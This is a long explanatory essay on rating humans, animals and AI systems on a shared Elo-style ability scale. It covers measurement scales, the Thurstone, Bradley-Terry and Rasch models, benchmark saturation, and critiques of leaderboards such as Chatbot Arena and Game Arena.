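# Ranking minds by general problem-solving ability on an Elo-style scale

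## What would it mean to put different minds on one ability scale?

An Elo rating is a number given to a competitor, usually a chess player. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. A player rated 1800 can expect to take about three of every four points from a player rated 1600. Ratings also predict results between players who have never met, such as a club player in Lima and another in Oslo, because a chain of games through other opponents connects them.

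The proposal is to extend Elo-style rating from chess to problem-solving in general. Many kinds of mind (people, animals, AI systems, teams of any of these) would attempt many kinds of problem, or compete directly, and a statistical procedure would infer one number for each mind from the results. A crow and a chatbot could be compared without facing the same puzzle, as long as enough other minds and problems linked them.

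Parts of such a scale already exist. *AGI-Elo*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, treats each attempt at a task as a contest between solver and task. It therefore rates individual test cases together with the AI models or humans that attempt them, across vision, language and action. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each AI model a single score estimated from many benchmarks (fixed sets of problems for scoring AI systems). Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports recent ECI scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

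### Ability as an inference from results

Ability can't be observed directly, so a rating estimates it from observed results, such as a player winning a game, a pigeon pecking the wrong key, or a program returning the right integer. The estimate requires many results because luck affects each one, and strong players sometimes lose to weak ones. It also depends on the type of contest. A rating based only on five-minute chess measures ability at five-minute chess, even if it is labeled as something broader. The calculation will produce a rating from almost any table of wins and losses, including one that mixes chess with weightlifting, so the existence of a rating is no evidence that the results reflect a single ability.

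An Elo rating is relative. Adding 500 points to every chess player's rating would not change any predictions, because they depend only on the differences between ratings. IQ scores are relative in another way. They are normalised to the human population, according to an article in The Conversation on testing mammals and machines. A score of 100 means average for people, which gives no guidance on where to put a dog. An absolute score, such as the number of digits a subject can repeat from memory, means something even if only one subject exists, and it does not change when others improve.

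If every AI system improved by the same amount each year, a scale re-normed each year to the current systems would show no change. An Elo-style scale can show this progress, but only if some old competitors or problems stay in the pool as a fixed point of comparison.

### Order, gaps and zero

What one may do with such numbers depends on the kind of scale they form. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether anyone can measure human sensation, with little progress toward agreement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, responded by classifying scales according to which changes to the numbers preserve their information.

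An ordinal scale records only order, so its numbers can be changed in any way that preserves their order. Stevens's standard example is the hardness scale for minerals. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured, so only the unit and the zero point can be changed (x′ = ax + b, with a positive). A ratio scale has a true zero, so only the unit can be changed (x′ = ax).

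Temperature can be measured on an ordinal, interval or ratio scale. Ranking cups of water by touch gives an ordinal scale. A Celsius thermometer gives an interval scale, on which the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. But water at 20 degrees is not twice as hot as water at 10. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68 and 50, which have a different ratio. Comparing temperatures as ratios requires the Kelvin scale, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, a summary of Stevens's later classification, lists as a ratio scale. In kelvins the two cups are at about 293 and 283, so the warmer one is about 3.5 per cent hotter.

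If the ECI is an ordinal scale, its scores of 166, 164 and 162 only rank GPT-6 Astra above Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.1 above GPT-5.6 Sol, and scores of 90, 12 and 11 would give the same ranking. The two gaps can be called equal only if the index is an interval scale. Calling one system twice as able as another would also require a true zero for ability, which Stevens thought psychologists could do without. He thought intelligence was usefully assessed on "ordinal scales which try to approximate interval scales".

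Whether scores can show that AI progress is speeding up depends on how well they approximate an interval scale. Suppose the best AI system scores 1, 2 and 3 in successive years, so progress looks steady. Squaring the scores gives 1, 4 and 9, which looks like acceleration, while taking their logarithms makes progress seem to slow down. All three versions rank the systems identically, so even a reliable ranking cannot show whether progress is speeding up without information about the intervals between scores.

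### Two roots: correlated tests and paired comparisons

The idea that one number might summarise performance on very different tasks goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), Spearman compared pupils' standing in classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical talent and their ability to tell two tones apart. Every pair of these measures correlated positively, from 0.40 for pitch and music to 0.83 for classics and French (0 means no correlation and 1 a perfect one). This pattern is now called the positive manifold. Spearman attributed it to a common function that all the activities use to different degrees, and provisionally named it General Intelligence. The pitch figures came from only 22 pupils, all of whom took music lessons, and Spearman wanted far more evidence before anyone accepted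 the law as general. A correlation also doesn't provide a unit of ability, because it measures how closely two sets of results agree on pupils' relative standing without showing how far apart any two pupils are.

Distances came from Louis Thurstone at the University of Chicago in 1927. The starting point was a practical one: people cannot easily put a number on the excellence of a handwriting specimen, but they can look at two and pick the better. They are also inconsistent, and pick differently on different occasions. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, turned the inconsistency into a ruler. Each specimen produces an impression that fluctuates from one viewing to the next in a bell curve around a typical value S, with a spread σ. The specimen that makes the stronger impression at that moment wins the comparison. If specimen 1 wins nearly always, the two typical values must lie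 far apart relative to the fluctuations; if it wins barely more than half the time, they must lie close together. In full, the law is

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

where r is the correlation between the two fluctuations, and x₁₂ is the observed proportion of wins after conversion into standard deviations of a bell curve (50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1).

In the simplest case, every specimen fluctuates independently and by the same amount. With that common spread as the unit, the law reduces to S₁ − S₂ = 1.414 x₁₂. Suppose judges prefer A to B 76 per cent of the time, and B to C 76 per cent of the time. Each percentage converts to x = 0.71, which puts A one unit above B and B one unit above C. A should then lie two units above C, so judges who compare A with C directly should prefer A about 92 per cent of the time. If they prefer A only 80 per cent of the time,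 this simple version of the law does not hold for these specimens.

Because the method can fail in this way, it does more than record judgments. Looking back on the law in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called its unit "frankly subjective" but stressed that it provides checks of internal consistency. If we replace handwriting with players, and impressions with how well each plays on the day, the result is close to a chess rating, which uses a slightly different curve.

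The scale still depends on conventions. Its zero is arbitrary, so one of the specimens is assigned zero. Its unit is the size of a fluctuation. Thurstone also chose the bell shape, spacing the scale so that fluctuations would fit it, and called the result "at best an artificial construct". He expected that only one shape of fluctuation would give consistent distances, and thought that showing this by experiment might be the most fundamental discovery in psychological measurement. This had not been shown in 1927, and the bell curve stayed in use because it fitted the data closely.

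There is also a practical limit, because a gap can be measured only if the weaker side sometimes wins. A 99 per cent win rate corresponds to 3.3 of Thurstone's units and a 99.9 per cent rate to 4.4, so changing nine results in a thousand shifts the estimate by more than one unit. At 100 per cent, Thurstone's law gives no finite distance.

### Why forecasters want a common score

Benchmarks for AI have the same limit. A test can't separate a bad model from a much worse one if both score 0 per cent, or a good model from a much better one if both score close to 100. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* that a benchmark can compare models only while their scores are in the middle of its range, and that AI systems now pass through the middle so fast that no single test covers a long trend.

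A recent case is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI launched in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, each spending weeks on a question from their own field, and Epoch once suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of them for decades. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), puts the best score at launch at about 5 per cent; Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, gave 6.3 per cent that month. Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent on its *GPT-6 Astra* launch page.

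The two scores come from different versions of the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43, of which two are public. That change is too small to explain the rise, since 31 problems stayed the same. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6 per cent means it solved 40 of the 41 private problems, so a better model could beat it by only one problem.

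A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score it seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable but not close to that limit, they call it stagnation. They examined 60 text benchmarks, dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the expected noise in that gap, and found high or very high saturation in 29. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 per cent had high or very high saturation.

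The count of 29 is less certain than it looks. The index responds to top scores being close together, whether they are high or low, so it can also flag tests on which the top models are stuck at low scores. It also heavily discounts the size of large tests, treating one with 10,000 questions as if it had 100, which makes the noise look bigger. A 10,000-question test with top scores of 92 and 90 per cent rates as highly saturated with the discount but hardly saturated without it. When Akhtar and colleagues dropped the discount in a sensitivity check, only 18.3 per cent of benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although the ranking from least to most saturated stayed much the same.

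When a test saturates, developers move to another, which leaves a break in the record. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the makers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on MMLU or MATH-500, two older tests on which the Indian models in its comparison do best. Scores from the new test can't simply be added to the old curve. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4, scored 3 per cent. The other four scored zero, so the test can't show any differences in ability among them.

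A common scale would link different tests through the minds that take them, much as Elo links chess players through shared opponents. Ho and colleagues combined results for about 200 models on about 40 benchmarks, giving each model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty. They explicitly compare their method to Elo. An early model and a late one can then be compared through the models and tests between them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number oversimplifies, and that developers can tune a model to particular benchmarks without making it better in general.

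Whether such a score is believable, for AI systems or for minds in general, depends on whether it can be computed, whether it describes something real, and whether its units mean anything. Computing it requires results that link every mind to every other, and contests close enough that the weaker side sometimes succeeds. Whether it describes something real is uncertain because rankings can differ by subject. Lee reports a record 170 for GPT-6 Astra on mathematics benchmarks alone, but Fable 5.1 leads it by 167 to 164 on software engineering, so which of the two is abler overall depends partly on how much mathematics is included. As for the units, the two points between 166 and 164 might represent the same amount of ability as the two between 164 and 162, or they might be equal only because of the curve the statisticians chose.

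## How do wins and losses across many contests become a rating?

Most modern ratings rest on a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive number called its strength, π, and sets the chance that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

The odds of a win are therefore the ratio of the two strengths. A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four, at odds of 3 to 1.

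Elo ratings take their name from Arpad Elo, the physicist who designed them for American chess. The formula now in general use, as Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, give it, looks different:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The Elo model is the Bradley-Terry model with strengths written on a logarithmic scale. If a player with strength π has rating R = 400 log₁₀ π, then π = 10^(R/400). Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula and dividing top and bottom by π_A gives the Elo formula. The 400 is a convention that makes a 400-point lead correspond to odds of 10 to 1 and an 800-point lead to odds of 100 to 1.

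Because ratings are logarithms of strengths, the gaps between them add up along a chain, as they do in Thurstone's law. In the earlier example, where A beats B 76 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often, the Elo formula predicts that A beats C 91 per cent of the time, while Thurstone's bell curve predicts 92 per cent. The two curves differ substantially only for very lopsided contests.

Unlike ratings, strengths have a true zero. According to the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, they form a ratio scale of winning odds, on which a player of zero strength always loses and doubling a player's strength doubles its odds against anyone. But the odds of winning don't exactly measure how good a player is at the game. The best chess engines now never lose to a human, largely because they never make a clear mistake. Their strength relative to humans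 is therefore unlimited, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess.

### Updating a rating after each game

Chess federations revise ratings as results come in. The rule is

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

where S is the actual score (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss), E is the expected score from the Elo formula, and K sets how far one result can move a rating.

When a player rated 1600 meets one rated 1400, the favourite's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76. With K = 32, a win adds 32 × 0.24 = 7.7 points to the favourite's rating and a loss subtracts 32 × 0.76 = 24.3. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. If the ratings are right, the favourite gains 7.7 points in about 76 games out of 100 and loses 24.3 in the other 24, so the changes cancel. If the favourite instead wins 90 per cent of the time, its rating at first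 climbs by an average of 4.5 points a game. The climb slows as the gap between the players widens, and stops when the gap reaches about 382 points, where the expected score is 0.90.

A large K lets a rating follow a fast-improving player, but it also makes the rating fluctuate more with luck. The order of the games matters too. Suppose two players start at 1500, play each other twice with K = 32, and win one game each. The winner of the first game rises to 1516, then loses 17.5 points in the second and finishes at 1498.5, about three points behind the opponent despite their identical records.

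Giving recent games more weight is reasonable for people, because those games are better evidence of present ability. An AI model's ability stays the same between games once its developer stops changing it, so the order of its results is not evidence of its ability. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two AI models, began with Elo updates and later switched to fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all its votes together. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes the fitted version as better grounded, as long as the Bradley-Terry model's conditions hold.

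### Fitting every result at once

The usual method is maximum likelihood. Pick a trial set of ratings, work out the probability that the model gives to each result that actually happened, and multiply these probabilities together. The best ratings are the ones with the largest product. In practice the computer adds logarithms instead. If θ is a rating in units of log-odds, it maximises the sum, over all games, of

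log [1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_winner − θ_loser)))]

The maximum-likelihood ratings make each player's expected number of wins against its actual opponents equal the number it won. A player that wins 60 per cent of its contests against strong opponents is therefore rated above one that wins 60 per cent against weak opponents. Ties need an extra rule. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Chatbot Arena counts a tie as one win and one loss, and counts each decisive vote twice so that ties and decisive votes carry equal weight.

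Since only differences between ratings matter, someone has to fix one rating by convention. Chatbot Arena set the model mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1 at 1,114 and scored every other model relative to it.

The competitors must also form one connected group. If crows compete only with crows and chatbots only with chatbots, the results determine the gaps within each group but not the gap between the groups. Adding 1,000 points to every crow's rating would not change the predictions for contests within either group. A few matches between the groups would help only if both sides won some. If the chatbots won every one, the gap would have no finite value, as with Thurstone's law. Singh and colleagues cite the general condition, which Ford proved in 1957. For every way of dividing the competitors into two groups, each group must have at least one win against the other.

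Ratings can also put competitors in the wrong order when too few pairs of them meet. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 games among seven models whose true ratings ran from 1000 to 1450. The fitted ratings recovered the true order when every model could play every other, but misplaced four of the seven when each could play only some of the others.

Chains of opponents are useful only if they predict direct results. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes covering 129 models. For each pair with enough shared opponents, it compared the log-odds in direct votes with those implied by the shared opponents. For models from different developers, the two matched on average, with a slope of 0.99 where 1 would be perfect.

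Predictions were less accurate for related models. Results against shared opponents implied that Llama 3 70B should win 60.3 per cent of decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, but it won 64.7 per cent of 7,797. Between versions of one model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as predicted, so a version predicted to win 70 per cent of decisive votes would win about 76 per cent.

The correlation term in Thurstone's law may explain this. Two near-copies tend to do well and badly on the same requests, so their fluctuations largely cancel and a small real difference decides more of the votes. The size of the effect depends on how the calculation treats ties, and the factor falls to 1.21 if it keeps them all. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave 1.24. Correcting for the effect barely changes the order of the leaderboard. The error matters mostly to someone asking how much better a new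 version is than the one it replaces, as forecasters often do.

### How sure is the rating?

A newcomer with one win can have the same Elo rating as a veteran of a thousand games, even though the newcomer's ability is much less certain. In the 1990s the statistician Mark Glickman developed Glicko, which gives each player a second number, the rating deviation, that expresses this uncertainty as a standard deviation. Newcomers start at 1500 with a deviation of 350, so a 95 per cent range for their ability runs from about 814 to 2186. The deviation shrinks as they play and grows if they stop.

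The rating deviation also controls how fast a rating moves, so there is no need to choose a single K. If a newcomer beats an opponent with a precisely known rating of 1500, the newcomer's rating rises by 175 points and the deviation drops from 350 to 247. A veteran at 1500 with a deviation of 50 gains only 7 points from the same win.

TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers built for online Xbox games, extends this to teams and to games with more than two sides. It describes each player by a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, initially 25 and about 8.3, and commonly ranks players by μ − 3σ. A newcomer therefore starts near zero and can move up only through results. TrueSkill rates a team by adding up its members' abilities. That may suit a shooting game, but two mediocre mathematicians together do not equal a good one, so on a general scale it would be better to rate each team as a single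 competitor.

Even with a very large number of votes, the top place can depend on a few of them. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader on Chatbot Arena, and found that 0.003 per cent was enough, which is one or two votes in a set of 50,000. They picked these votes for maximum effect, so removing the same number at random would rarely change the leader. Their result shows that the lead was tiny, which a list of ranks does not show.

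### From one game to many

Everything so far concerns one kind of contest. A rating of general problem-solving ability must combine results from many kinds, and the mathematics does not determine how to combine them.

Suppose A beats B 90 per cent of the time at one game and 50 per cent at another. Averaging the win rates gives 70 per cent, which corresponds to a rating gap of 147 points. Rating the games separately gives gaps of 382 points and zero, which average 191, corresponding to a win rate of 75 per cent. If A instead wins 99 per cent of the time at the first game, the first method gives a gap of 186 points and the second gives 399.

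Averaging win rates across games estimates how often A would win if the game were chosen at random. Going from 90 to 99 per cent adds little to this average, because A wins only nine more games in every hundred. Averaging ratings treats the same step as a large gain in ability. Neither method is wrong, but a table of general ratings is hard to interpret unless its makers say which they used.

Fitting all results together is also a choice, because it weights each game by how often people happened to play it. If A and B play 900 of their 1,000 matches at the first game, A wins 86 per cent overall and the rating gap becomes 315 points.

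Games also differ in how much luck they involve, which changes how much difference in ability a rating point represents. A player who wins 60 per cent of single games is rated 70 points above the opponent. If organisers count a best-of-three match as one contest instead, the same player, with the same ability, wins 64.8 per cent of contests and leads by 106 points. With a best-of-seven match, the lead is 156. Averaging ratings across games therefore gives extra weight to games with little luck, unless someone first rescales the ratings to make them comparable.

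Lanctot and colleagues show how much the choice of method can affect a ranking. They used results from 57 Atari video games for eight players, including a random player, a human expert and several learning programs. One method rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 100 and averaged them. Over 10,000 rounds of sampling, it put an average of 26 per cent of pairs of players in the wrong order. An Elo fit, which used only who scored higher each time, got 1.1 per cent wrong. Soft Condorcet Optimization, a method from voting theory for finding the ranking with the fewest disagreements, got 0.8 per cent wrong.

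These figures depend on what counts as "wrong". Atari has no known true ranking, so Lanctot and colleagues used the ranking that disagrees least, on average, with the rankings for the 57 separate games. That standard ignores winning margins, so it favours methods that also ignore them. Soft Condorcet Optimization comes close to optimising that standard directly. On artificial data with a known true ranking and well-behaved scores, plain averaging was among the best methods. Elo did well on both the Atari and the artificial data, which is some reassurance for using it across games. But no set of ratings can reproduce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

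### Tournaments for general players

Kaggle Game Arena is a platform on which AI models play strategy games against each other. Google DeepMind launched it in 2025 with Kaggle, Google's data-science competition site. It opened with a three-day chess exhibition among eight models, which OpenAI's o3 won. The ranking came from an all-play-all system, and Google promised in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that every pair of models would play more than a hundred matches. According to Chessdom, the organisers reported 40 or more per pair for the first chess ranking, with models receiving the position as text and using no tools.

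Forty games are often too few to show which of two closely matched players is stronger. A 60 per cent score over 40 games has a standard error of almost 8 percentage points, so two equal players could easily produce it. The same score over 280 games, 40 against each of seven opponents, has a standard error of about 3 points, which is a good reason to fit all the results together instead of judging each pairing separately.

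In early 2026 the platform added poker and Werewolf, a game in which players argue over which of them is secretly a werewolf. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* presents Werewolf as a test of social deduction and poker as a test of handling risk. The Werewolf table of January 2026 lists an "Equilibrium Rating" instead of Elo. The name suggests one of the game-theoretic methods that Lanctot and colleagues describe, which rate players by their results against an equilibrium mix of opponents. An advantage of these methods is that entering many copies of one player does not change the other players' ratings.

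The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places in all the rankings at the time, so any weighted average of the ratings keeps them in the top two. The choice of weights affects only their order and the ranking of the models below them. The rankings cover only three games, a narrow sample of problem-solving, and Google has since released its Gemini 4 models.

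TextArena, which Leon Guertler and colleagues released in 2025, covers a much wider range of games. Its dozens of text games include negotiation, bluffing and word puzzles as well as board games. Models play online against each other and against people, and TrueSkill turns the results into ratings. The designers labelled games by the skills they require, such as persuasion or spatial thinking, so each model also gets a skill profile. All human players are listed as one competitor, "Humanity". This ranks people alongside models, but it combines strong and weak players into one rating that depends on who happened to play.

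When contests use well-known games, programmers can prepare for them in advance. A chess program can be superb at chess because its makers spent years on nothing else. An older series, the annual general game playing competitions held from 2005 to 2016, dealt with this problem by giving programs the rules of a game in a formal language shortly before they had to play it, so programmers could not tune their entries to that game. CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won three times, and WoodStock won in 2016.

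Of the three, these competitions come closest in one respect to testing general ability, because they reward working out a new game. But the organisers wrote the games, all of which had exact rules and clear winners. Contests in which the players write the problems are also possible. The competitions also named a champion each year, which does not show how far apart the entrants were.

### A rating measures whatever decides the win

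Visitors decide who wins on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), whereas in chess the rules do. A visitor types any request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. The resulting score estimates how good a model is at winning these votes, which can depend on anything visitors like about an answer as well as on whether it solves their problem.

In April 2025, for example, the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to an LMArena statement quoted by Willison (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. It published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version as a separate entry.

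Singh and colleagues tested the effect of such tuning. They trained three copies of one language model, with conversations from the site making up 0, 30 and 70 per cent of the training data. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, and the win rates were 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent. The improvement did not carry over to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, on which the copies scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent.

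LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that an AI judge, not human voters, decided the contests on ArenaHard. This is a fair objection to treating the result as a gain in Arena score, but it does not undermine the more general finding that training for one kind of contest more than doubled success at it and left scores on another test flat.

A model's rating depends on the mix of requests as much as on the judges. English fell from more than 80 per cent of requests in April 2023 to close to half by January 2025, while Russian rose from 1 per cent to more than 15. A model with good Russian would have risen in the ratings over that time without changing. Singh and colleagues also mention a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

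Factors unrelated to the answers also influence votes. When Arena's operators began drawing votes from ordinary one-model chats, they found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 the operators added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit. This kind of correction requires someone to have noticed the bias and be able to label it in the data.

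### "The Leaderboard Illusion" and the reply

Selective reporting can distort a rating even when every vote is honest. Singh and colleagues examined two million Chatbot Arena battles and 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclose this. They mainly objected that companies could privately test several unreleased variants of a model under false names, see the scores, and publish only the variant they chose. They counted 27 such variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

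The best of several noisy scores is, on average, too high, but the size of the error is disputed. Using simulations, Singh and colleagues report in one place that the gain is about 100 points with 10 variants, and in another that it is about 50 points with 20. These figures are inconsistent, because if variants' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 should be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average and the best of 20 about 1.9, which implies standard deviations of roughly 65 and 27 points. LMArena replied that the simulated spread was arbitrary, and put the real effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

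Eleven points is about what luck alone would produce. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would appear to lead the average by about 14. Fresh votes remove this lead, as LMArena says. But variants also differ in how much voters like them, and those differences will remain in fresh votes.

Singh and colleagues tested both cases on the live site. Two identical copies of one small model scored 1069 and 1052, well within the margins of error, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them and margins that only just overlapped. LMArena's view is that a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. That is reasonable if the aim is to find out which model people prefer, but less so if the score is supposed to reflect general ability,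 because a company with 27 attempts can search harder for whatever pleases voters than a company with one. Willison added that the public could have learned something from the unpublished scores about how well these companies were doing.

Singh and colleagues also found that companies had unequal access to the site's data. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) shared 29.7 per cent. This matters because 7.3 per cent of the requests from December 2024 came up again, word for word, the next month. LMArena countered that open models made up 40.9 per cent of the leaderboard's activity, not 8.8 per cent. Much of this disagreement is over which models count as open, since the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the open-weight ones brings Singh and colleagues' own total to nearly 39 per cent.

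Their last criticism applies to any long-running scale. The site had stopped or almost stopped showing voters 205 of the 243 models, but officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps the score it earned on older requests. To test the effect, Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task, and shifted the mix from one kind to the other halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the final ranking, including the order of the models that remained.

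The operators have since changed several practices. Since June 2025 they have listed retired models publicly, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*. In July 2025 they began giving less weight to battles between models that appear often, which widened the margins of error and produced more ties. Since September 2025 any model that was tested privately before release has been labeled "preliminary" until it receives enough new votes.

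Two of the main recommendations remain unmet. Singh and colleagues wanted a public limit on private variants, suggesting three at a time, and permanent publication of every score. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, still allows multiple variants and sends their results privately to the company. It also says that reweighting keeps scores unbiased however often each model appears. Reweighting can correct for unequal numbers of votes, but not for the lack of a retired model's answers to today's requests. To compare old and new models fairly, the operators would have to keep some of the old ones in the contests.

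## How can minds be rated against problems instead of each other?

Some chess websites rate puzzles as well as players. Solving a puzzle counts as a win for the player, failing counts as a win for the puzzle, and both ratings change by the usual Elo rule. A puzzle's rating rises when strong players fail to solve it, and a new player can earn a rating from puzzles alone.

The same method works for any problem whose solution someone can check, and it avoids some of the difficulties of direct contests. A crow and a chatbot don't need a game that both can play. Visitors don't vote on the answers, so a charming wrong answer gets no credit. A problem also stays the same from year to year, so it provides a fixed comparison of the kind Chatbot Arena loses when it retires an AI model. But the comparison stays fixed only while solvers have no access to the answer. Once a puzzle and its solution appear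 in an AI model's training data, the puzzle becomes easier for that model, and its old rating overstates its difficulty.

### The Rasch model

To turn the Bradley-Terry model into a model of problem-solving, replace the second player with a problem. If the solver has strength π and the problem has strength δ, then

P(solve) = π / (π + δ)

and the odds of solving the problem are π/δ. Now write the solver's ability as θ = ln π and the problem's difficulty as b = ln δ. The log-odds become a simple difference:

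log-odds of solving = θ − b

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published this model in 1960 for use with school tests. It is the simplest form of item response theory, a family of models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of problems together, based on who solved which problems. The Elo formula is the same curve in different units, with one unit of θ equal to 400/ln 10, or about 174, Elo points.

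Suppose one solver gets 50 per cent of a set of problems right and another gets 33 per cent. The first solver's odds of success are 1 to 1, twice the second's odds of 1 to 2. Doubling the odds raises an Elo rating by 400 log₁₀ 2, or about 120 points.

That figure assumes that all the problems are equally hard. If half are rated 400 points below the better solver and half 400 points above, the better solver solves 91 per cent of the easy ones and 9 per cent of the hard ones, which is still 50 per cent overall. The other solver would have to be about 294 points behind to score 33 per cent on this set. Scores change less with ability on a set of mixed difficulty, because only some of the problems are near any given solver's level.

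Rasch's formula also follows from requiring the ratio of two solvers' odds to be the same on every problem, so that if A has twice B's odds on one problem, A has twice B's odds on all of them. The odds must then be a number for the solver multiplied by a number for the problem. Calling the first number π and the second 1/δ gives π/δ.

Under the Rasch model, solvers' abilities cancel out when we compare two problems using only the people who solved exactly one of them. If 60 people solved only the first problem and 20 solved only the second, the second is three times as strong an opponent, or 191 Elo points harder. This is equivalent to 80 games between the two problems, of which the second won 60. The expected ratio is the same whether the solvers are schoolchildren or professors. If the two groups give clearly different ratios, the model is wrong for these problems.

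Another consequence is that when everyone attempts the same problems, a solver's rating depends only on how many it solves. Someone who solves only the ten hardest gets the same rating as someone who solves only the ten easiest. Solving only the hardest would be a reason to suspect cheating, a faulty answer key, or a kind of ability that the scale doesn't describe.

A chess player's performance varies from day to day, but a typical image classifier gives the same answer every time it sees the same image, so its chance of success on that image is either 0 or 100 per cent. For such a program, a predicted 70 per cent chance of success has to mean that it solves about 70 per cent of the problems with a given rating.

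Ford's condition for a finite rating also applies when solvers are rated against problems. Neither a problem that every solver fails nor a solver that fails every problem has a finite rating.

### When some problems separate solvers better than others

A question that strong solvers nearly always get right and weak ones nearly always get wrong tells us a lot about who is strong. An ambiguous question tells us less. The two-parameter model allows for this by giving each problem a discrimination, a, which sets how sharply success rises with ability:

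log-odds of solving = a(θ − b)

The link function is the curve that turns the gap between ability and difficulty into a chance of success, and a controls how steep it is. The Rasch model is the special case in which a is the same for every problem.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example from the ECI, which uses this model with whole benchmarks in place of problems. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4. But WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21, so an AI model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20 to 80 per cent on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

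The extra parameter improves the fit. For an AI model with an ECI of 130, these slopes give expected scores of 23 per cent on WeirdML and 4 per cent on ARC-AGI. A common slope of 0.13 would give 12 per cent on both.

The cost is that a step in ability no longer has one meaning. Ten ECI points multiply the odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI. In Elo terms, the same ten points are worth 139 on one benchmark and 365 on the other. We can still say which of two AI models is abler, but "twice the odds" is now true only on problems with a particular slope. (Whether the intervals on such a scale mean anything is a separate question, which bears on forecasting.)

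Difficulty also loses some of its meaning, because which benchmark is harder depends on the ability of the AI model taking it. A model at ECI 130 does better on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, while one at ECI 165 should score 83 per cent on WeirdML and 98 per cent on ARC-AGI. In the Rasch model, by contrast, the order of difficulty is the same for every test-taker.

Discrimination also determines how much each problem counts. In the two-parameter model, solving one problem with a discrimination of 2 adds as much to the total that determines a solver's rating as solving four with a discrimination of 0.5. The model estimates these weights from solvers' results. A problem gets a high weight if the solvers who succeed at it also succeed at the rest of the set, so an unusual problem gets a low weight even if it is an excellent test of something the rest of the set leaves out.

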